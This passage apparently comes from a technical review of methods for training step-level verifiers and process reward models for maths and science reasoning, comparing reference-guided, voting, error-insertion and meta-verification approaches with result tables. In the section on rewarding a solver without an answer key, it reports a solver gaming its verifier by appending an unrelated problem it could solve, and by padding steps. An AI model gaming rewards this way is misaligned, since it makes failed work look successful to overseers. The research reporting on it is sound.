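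The gains were much larger in science. Wu and Raghunathan repeated the experiment on SciKnowEval, a benchmark covering chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and split the problems in the same way. The table shows the accuracy they report.

| Solver | Verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | STV | 21.0% | 42.4% |
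| Qwen3-32B | none | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | none | 8.0% | 23.6% |

An accurate rejection helps even if the feedback is useless, because it prompts the solver to try a different answer. This helps most when a question has only a few plausible answers. The science results do not separate this effect from the value of the feedback.

### Isolating the feedback

In a further test on the mathematics problems, the researchers isolated the effect of the feedback by replacing the verifier's verdicts with true ones based on the answer key. In the baseline, the solver received only a message that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on Hard by 5.2 percentage points over the baseline, and feedback from the STV verifier added another 3.2 points.

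Training therefore improved the feedback as well as the verdicts. In the ordinary loop, the STV verifier's advantage on Hard was 6.8 points, so better feedback may account for roughly half of it. This estimate is rough because feedback may help by a different amount when the verdicts are always right.

Feedback that suggests a better method, or is clear enough for the solver to act on, can be more useful even if it locates the error no more accurately. The untrained verifier sometimes rejected a solution and then wrote feedback concluding that the answer was correct, which is unlikely to make the solver change anything.

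The STV verifier's feedback can also be confused. In one example, a watch that loses 2½ minutes a day is set at 1 p.m. on 15 March, and the solver has to find the correction needed when it shows 9 a.m. on 21 March. The watch has advanced 140 hours. The solver mistakenly treated these as 140 real hours, although slightly more time has passed because the watch runs slow. The STV verifier rejected the solution and marked the total of 140 hours as incorrect, then recalculated it and got 140 hours. Its last sentence mentions the actual elapsed time, which points towards the real mistake, but the feedback is to measure it in days rather than hours.

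In another example, the solver had to count cases in which a product is not divisible by 4. The STV verifier's feedback was to consider two factors that are even "but not both divisible by 2", which is impossible. The paper presents this feedback as a correct diagnosis because it also mentions divisibility by 4.

Wu and Raghunathan did not test whether the student finds the first error more often after training. Their main measure is whether the solver ends with the right answer, so the gain might come from better verdicts or more helpful hints. Running the verifier on ProcessBench before and after training would measure error-finding directly, provided the prompt asked for the position of the first error. They also did not measure how often the solver reached the right answer through flawed steps. If the solver turned a wrong solution into one like B, the loop would count it as a success.

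### Training the solver in the loop

The trained verifier can also help a solver learn. Wu and Raghunathan first trained a solver by ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. They then continued training it inside the loop, keeping the verifier's parameters fixed and rewarding the solver for a correct final answer. The table combines the Hard and Hardest splits and includes two alternatives to STV feedback.

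| Further training | Uses reference solutions | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | yes | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Loop with the solver's own feedback | no | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Loop with STV feedback | yes | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on a reference. Training in the loop raised accuracy after 20 rounds by 9.0 points with the solver's own feedback and by 12.9 points with STV feedback. It also improved first attempts, before any feedback. Additional ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute brought no gain.

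### How much the teacher knows

The student can learn to find errors from the teacher only if the teacher finds them. Wu and Raghunathan do not report how accurate their teacher's feedback is, and it may miss many errors. Their teacher is Qwen3-8B. In experiments by Qiu and Agarwal and by Maniparambil and colleagues, that model found an error in only a minority of flawed solutions, even when given a worked solution. Those experiments used different prompts and problems, so the STV teacher may have done better.

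A teacher can also use the reference to state the right answer without finding the mistake. In one example from Maniparambil's group, the problem asks for the residue of sin(1/*z*), the coefficient of 1/*z* in its series expansion. The answer is 1, but the candidate solution gave 0 on the grounds that the function has no poles. Given the reference, Qwen3-1.7B correctly wrote that the residue is 1, but the passages it quoted as errors were the candidate's final answer and a line from the model's own prompt. In a logic puzzle, the same model approved each wrong conclusion and then copied the reference answer.

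A reference may also be less necessary than STV's premise suggests. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model list the errors in wrong solutions without any reference. Another model, which had the answer, judged between 73% and 81% of the listed errors to be valid. This share hardly changed on passages from which the first model could rarely reach the right answer. But the researchers did not measure how many errors the first model missed, and they counted a listed error as valid even if the step only inherited an earlier error.

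### Compared with showing the reference at random

Reverse verification and STV both use a reference that may be missing when the verifier is in use, but they put it in different places.

| | Reverse verification | STV |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in the trained verifier's input | in about half of the examples | never |
| Source of the training signal | step labels from a judge with the reference | probabilities from a teacher with the reference, and the verdict reward |
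| Output | a score for each step | a verdict and written feedback |
| How answer matching can enter | through the verifier's own input or lenient labels | through a lenient teacher or the verdict reward |

An STV student has no reference to compare the candidate's last line with. All of its training examples have the same kind of input as a new question, while only about half do with the random switch.

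The teacher can still match answers. If it accepts candidate B because the result is $28, the student learns to accept B too. The student can do so without checking 4 × 3, for instance by recognising the kinds of solutions that are usually right.

The teacher's feedback on C is easier to learn from. The teacher may notice the error by comparing 38 with 28, but the student can find it by doing the subtraction. On a hard problem, the student may have no such alternative. If the teacher writes that the correct limit of a sequence is 1347, a student that cannot derive this number can only guess it, memorise it or learn to make similarly confident statements.

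### When the student cannot reach the teacher's conclusion

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, work out the best that a student can do in this position. They study solvers, but the argument applies to any student that imitates a teacher with extra information. The student cannot adjust its response to a reference it does not have. Its loss is therefore lowest when it gives the average of the teacher's probabilities over all the references that seem possible. For a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are,

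loss = loss against the average teacher + *I*(next token; reference | problem, text so far)

The last term is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the reference, and the student cannot reduce it. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.9 with one reference and 0.1 with another, both references are equally likely, and the student cannot tell which one applies. The student's best prediction is then 0.5, which leaves a loss of about 0.37 however long it trains. STV's Jensen–Shannon loss would leave a different amount, but the student still could not match both of the teacher's probabilities.

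This should affect a verifier less than a solver. A capable student can tell that 4 × 3 = 14 is wrong without the reference, so it can match the teacher's judgement of that step exactly. The remaining loss comes from statements that the student cannot derive from the problem and the candidate, such as a value that only the teacher has.

In Yang and Qin's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter solver, the trained student began to cite a "reference solution" that it had never received. One response reached a result, stated that the reference solution gave a different answer, and started to recheck the work. This leakage became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Yang and Qin think that the student first learns what the teacher's responses have in common. Details of individual references then dominate the updates, and the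 student starts to memorise links between problems and their references. *DemoPSD* (2026) gives the same explanation.

In their remedy, RLSD, a reward for the final answer determines whether the tokens in a solution become more or less likely, and the teacher's probabilities determine only by how much. RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks of questions about images, compared with 53.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.5% for imitation alone. Adding the reward and imitation losses, as STV does for verifiers, gave 52.9%. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, however, combining them worked better than using the reward alone, perhaps because feedback on an error depends less on the particular reference than a whole solution does.

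Leakage does not always grow during training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured it on TauBench, a test of models that handle customer requests with software tools, and found no increase. Leakage may depend on the kind of extra information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, considers information riskier the more it presupposes the solution, so by that standard a complete reference solution is risky.

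An experiment in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* supports this ranking. The teacher gives the student a critique and the reference answer, and the student rewrites its solution and is then trained to produce the rewrite without either. Removing only the answer lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.85 points, while removing only the critique lowered it by 5.90. With only the answer, the student did worse than one trained by ordinary imitation. The researchers suggest that it learned to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them. They trained each version only once, but the 5.90-point drop is well beyond the variation between repeated runs of their main method.

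### Adapting the teacher

The methods so far try to limit what the student copies. In *VISTA*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) train solvers and change the teacher instead. They question the assumption that a teacher with a reference is a better guide than the student at every token. This assumption can fail because the teacher may give high probability to words that make sense only to a reader who has the reference, or low probability to a valid step because it gives more to a different route. For example, a teacher whose reference is candidate A could give low probability to valid steps in candidate D.

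In one of their examples, which concerns an integral, the student wrote "We saw in the numerator", referring to its own earlier work. Given the same first four words, the teacher continued with "reference solution". Imitating the teacher at that point would push the student towards citing a text it does not have.

VISTA keeps the usual training of the student and adds a second update:

1. The student attempts a problem without the reference.
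2. A program compares its final answer with the known one. If they differ, the teacher stays the same.
3. If they agree, the method finds the 16 or 32 tokens at which the teacher's and student's probabilities differ most.
4. At those tokens only, training moves the teacher towards the student.

Changing only a few tokens preserves the difference between teacher and student, which the student needs to keep learning. With the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three sets of contest problems also depended on which attempts the teacher learned from. It was 66.9% with attempts that had right answers, 65.8% with all attempts, and 64.5% with only those that had wrong answers. With a fixed teacher, it was 64.8%.

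When the teacher answered 100 training problems with the reference available, the share of its responses that openly cited the reference fell from 63% before adaptation to 48% after, although the prompt had always included an instruction not to copy or paraphrase it. The researchers did not measure how often the student cited a reference, which is the failure that matters in practice.

The gains in accuracy over a fixed teacher were small:

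| Model | Fixed teacher | VISTA | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 44.0% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 64.3% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 66.9% | 2.1 |

Each figure averages the best result on each contest, even when those results come from different stages of training. The largest gain is also uncertain because it relies on a score of 73.9% on AIME 2025, while the paper's stage-by-stage results for the same model never exceed 71.9% on that contest. Using 71.9% would reduce the gain to about 1.5 points. The results for the fixed teacher come from an earlier paper, and Ding and colleagues used a different learning rate for the student, so adapting the teacher may not account for the whole gain.

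Nobody has yet combined VISTA with STV, and doing so would require changing VISTA's test for useful attempts. The test compares final answers, so a solution like B can influence the teacher because its result is right. The closest equivalent for a verifier would be to adapt the teacher whenever the student's verdict is right. The feedback on the slow watch would pass this new test, even though it called a correct total wrong.

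## Training step verifiers without reference answers

Wu and Raghunathan keep the reference out of the verifier's input, but their teacher still needs it. Many problems have no answer key, and a proof may have no final answer. Researchers have therefore looked for other sources of training labels, including repeated checks by one model, deliberately inserted errors, and a second model that reviews the first one's criticisms.

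### Sixteen checks instead of an answer key

In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B, the labelling judge, then checked each solution 16 times without the answer. Each time, it explained and marked every step, then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The researchers combined the results of the 16 checks. They later renamed the method ScalePRM.

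The researchers combined the checks in several ways. Outcome voting takes the majority of the 16 overall verdicts and keeps a random check that agrees with it. For candidate B, this could be a check that rejects the solution but marks the wrong step as the error. Step voting takes a majority on each step and keeps a check that matches the majority on every step. In self-critique, the judge reviews its own check for missed errors and false alarms, then writes a corrected version.

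Each method produced about 63,000 examples, which the researchers used to train two kinds of 14-billion-parameter verifier. One outputs only its marks and verdict, while the other also explains each mark. For comparison, they also created reference-guided labels by giving the judge the final answer. The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | Marks only | Marks with explanations |
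|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check and self-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome voting | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome voting and self-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step voting | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reference-guided | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Reference-guided labels beat those from a single unaided check by 2.5 points for one kind of verifier and 3.4 for the other. Step voting did better still, but it used 16 checks, while the reference-guided labels apparently used only one, judging by their description. The experiment therefore shows that repeated checks can make up for a missing reference. The researchers did not try 16 checks with the reference, which would be closer to AURORA's labelling, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reference would improve repeated checks.

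Step voting's lead of 1.1 points (67.5 against 66.4) is also too small to establish that it is better. Each of Zheng and colleagues' four collections has 207 to 759 flawed solutions and 193 to 406 sound ones. If a verifier is right about two thirds of the time on both kinds, its average F1 has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test solutions alone. If two verifiers made unrelated mistakes, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error here is smaller because both verifiers judged the same solutions, but their results would need a correlation above about 0.8 for the lead to be statistically significant. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty.

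Step voting led on all four collections for both kinds of verifier. These eight comparisons are not independent, but they make it unlikely that step voting is much worse than reference-guided labelling.

None of these verifiers receives the reference answer as input, so the experiment compares labelling methods and does not test reverse verification. The scores are also not comparable with the 73.7 that Universal-PRM-7B scored without a reference, because Tan and colleagues started from a model already specialised in mathematics and had eleven times as much training data.

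### Rewarding a solver without an answer key

Rahman's group then used the verifiers trained on step-voted labels to reward a 7-billion-parameter solver. The reward was 1 if the solution's format was valid and the verifier's overall verdict was positive, and 0 otherwise. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published results for each benchmark.

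| Reward | Single attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Comparison with the answer key | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Verifier that only marks steps | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Verifier that explains its marks | 47.4% | 45.2% |

As a reward, the verifier that explains its marks beat the answer key by more than three points on both measures, while the other verifier was about level with the answer key. The other verifier was slightly better at locating errors on ProcessBench, but this did not make it more useful as a reward.

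The reward does not use the step marks directly, and the final question in the judge's prompt is whether the answer is correct. Candidate B's answer is correct, so the literal reply is yes, even if the verifier has marked the first line wrong. Under the self-critique prompt, a verdict that contradicts the step marks counts as a mistake, but the best verifiers were trained with step voting, which does not include self-critique. Rahman and colleagues measured only the solver's final answers, so their results do not show how often the solver was rewarded for flawed working.

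The solver also found ways to exploit the verifier. Before the researchers enforced strict format rules, it learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 when the correct answer was 204, but received full reward after adding a matrix multiplication and doing it correctly. A program that checked the answer against the reference would have rejected this solution. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the solver split simple operations into many steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

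### When the checks share a mistake

Majority voting fails when most checks miss an error, but one of them may still find it. If each of 16 independent checks has a 30% chance of finding the error, at least one will find it 99.7% of the time.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found this pattern in competition proofs. Majority voting barely helped, so they rejected a proof if any check found a fault. Their best version checks the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts of it. On 300 proofs, this version raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about two thirds to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs that the model accepted from 92% to 86%.

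Rejecting a solution when any check objects also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a sound solution 5% of the time, at least one of 16 independent checks will do so 56% of the time. Huang's group reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the benchmark counted as sound, and judged only two of the objections baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 baseless. ScalePRM's judge is a similarly sized model from the same family, so rejecting on any objection might add many false errors to its labels.

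Adding more checks does not help catch an error that all of them miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes how these shared errors limit reliability, similar to the limit that Agrawal's group proved for best-of-*N*. Rahman's group saw a more extreme failure when they rewarded a solver for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. The solver's accuracy collapsed after 150 training steps because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

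Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a verifier without an answer key or written checks. They put a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to these signs. Candidate B has five possible labellings, one for an error at each step and one for no error. The method scores several solutions together and trains the verifier to choose labellings with a high joint score. This score may also be high whenever all the solutions have the same label, even if that label is wrong, so the researchers had to correct for this.

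Gadetsky's verifier averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same model judging solutions one at a time. ScalePRM's verifier started from the same model and reached 67.5, but it was trained with labels from a newer and larger judge. When choosing among eight solutions, Gadetsky's verifier did about as well as verifiers trained with labels or answer keys, averaging 60.1% on three benchmarks compared with their 60.0% to 60.8%.

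### Inserting a known error

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a correct chain of reasoning, insert an error at a chosen step and recalculate everything after it. They therefore know where the first error is without judging any solutions.

The method could change the second line of candidate A to 2 × 5 = 8. It would first confirm that this line does not follow from the problem and the line before it, then recalculate the rest as 12 + 8 = 20 and 50 − 20 = 30. The correct and flawed versions share their first line, and the flawed one goes wrong at step 2.

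The error could go in any of the four lines:

| Step | Candidate A | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Error at step 3 | Error at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | **4 × 3 = 10** | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 | **2 × 5 = 8** | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 3 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 12 + 8 = 20 | **12 + 10 = 20** | 12 + 10 = 22 |
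| 4 | 50 − 22 = 28 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 | **50 − 22 = 30** |

All four flawed versions end at $30, so comparing their answers with the correct answer of $28 shows that each version is wrong but not which step contains the error. A verifier that always marked the last step as wrong would be right for one of the four versions.

Chi and Wang use logical rules instead of arithmetic. A typical rule is that exactly one of two facts is true, and an inserted error might be to treat both as true. A symbolic prover, a program that works out what follows from given facts and rules, checks the chain and recalculates the steps after the error. The method then turns the correct chain and the one with the error into ordinary prose about the same people and events. The training set has 20,000 examples with eleven types of error, and the labels mark every step from the first error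 onwards as wrong.

Some of the flawed chains still reach the right conclusion. In one example, a chain uses a fact before establishing it but reaches the same conclusion as the correct chain, so answer matching would accept both. About 21% of the examples contain structural errors like this, in which a step may be true but lacks proper support. The labels can be strict. Repeating a valid step counts as an error, whereas Lightman's labellers could have marked it neutral.

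The researchers trained two verifiers on this data and used each to choose among eight solutions per problem on seven tests of logical reasoning. Choosing with the trained verifier instead of the untrained model raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Majority voting averaged 54.0% for Qwen. For Llama, the paper reports a majority voting average of 57.4%, but the results it lists for the seven tests average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead of the trained verifier. At least one published figure must be wrong, because on one test majority voting scores higher than the share of problems with any correct answer among the eight solutions.

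The training carried over poorly to mathematics. Llama's ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still far below the scores of the verifiers trained on mathematical solutions. The gap reflects the change of subject as well as the quality of the labels. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the variety of errors that language models make.

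### Checking whether the faults are real

A verifier can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the actual flaw. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while training a model to check proofs. The verifier lists any faults and scores the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, its reward depended only on whether it used the required format and how close its score was to an expert's.

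Under that rule, a verifier could give candidate B a score of 0 because "the customer paid too much" and receive full reward, even though it invented that fault and missed both real ones. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and judges whether the named faults exist and justify the score.

Training took three stages. The researchers first trained an ordinary verifier on proofs that experts had scored. Experts then rated that verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings through reinforcement learning. Finally, the researchers trained the verifier again with a new reward:

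*R* = *R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*_meta

Here *s*′ is the verifier's score for the proof, *s* is the expert's, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. Rejecting B for an invented reason now earns 0. Naming one real fault and one invented fault earns 0.5, even if the score is right.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself measured this quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. In Wu and Raghunathan's comparison, this type of reward had little effect, though they used a general-purpose model as the meta-verifier.

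The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier names. Under its prompt, an analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones. A verifier that accepted B would therefore pass the meta-verifier's check for invented faults, and only the expert's score would reduce its reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses the same approach for image verifiers and likewise requires an explanation only for a rejection.

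This gap matters more in the last two rounds of training, when Shao's group labelled new proofs automatically instead of relying on experts. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a fault. An analysis was accepted if a majority of its reviews confirmed it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were accepted, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

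If any single objection is enough to reject a solution, reviewing the objections first reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, 16 checks wrongly rejected a sound solution 56% of the time. If a review removed 90% of false objections and kept 90% of true ones, that rate would fall to about 8%, while the chance of finding a real error would stay above 99%. This calculation assumes independent checks, so it does not apply to an error that the verifier always misses.

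The full system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. Experts graded the proofs. These results required a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. They do not isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

### Compared with reverse verification

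| Method | Need for an answer key | Main labelling cost | Room for answer matching | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse verification | for labelling and about half of the verifier's inputs | several judge runs per solution | in both the judge and the verifier | leniency towards B; wrong references |
| ScalePRM | none | 16 judge runs per solution | the judge can work out an answer and match it | mistakes that most checks share |
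| Error insertion | none, but needs a correct chain | building, checking and translating the chains | matching cannot locate the error | errors outside the templates |
| Meta-verification | none | experts at first, then many analyses and reviews | little for proofs without a final answer | faults that every analysis misses |

An answer key can save a lot of computing. ScalePRM needed about a million checks for its 64,000 solutions, while one reference-guided check per solution would take 64,000. If a key already exists, using it adds almost no expense. For a new kind of problem, running more checks may be cheaper than finding people to solve the problems.

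ScalePRM's results do not clearly confirm that a reference helps most on problems the judge cannot solve. Training on reference-guided labels instead of labels from a single unaided check raised the score of the verifier that only marks steps by 3.2 points on GSM8K, the easiest collection, and by 2.1 on Omni-MATH, the hardest. But these gains are grouped by the difficulty of the test problems, not the training problems, most of which the judge may have been able to solve.

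Error insertion could also make reverse verification safer. A verifier given $28 and the four flawed versions of candidate A would still have to check the lines to find the first error. Inserting one arithmetic error and recalculating would change the result, so it would not produce candidate B. A team could create B by inserting a second error that cancels the first, and answer matching would then give the wrong verdict on the whole solution. Chi and Wang insert only one error in each chain and do not give their verifiers a reference.
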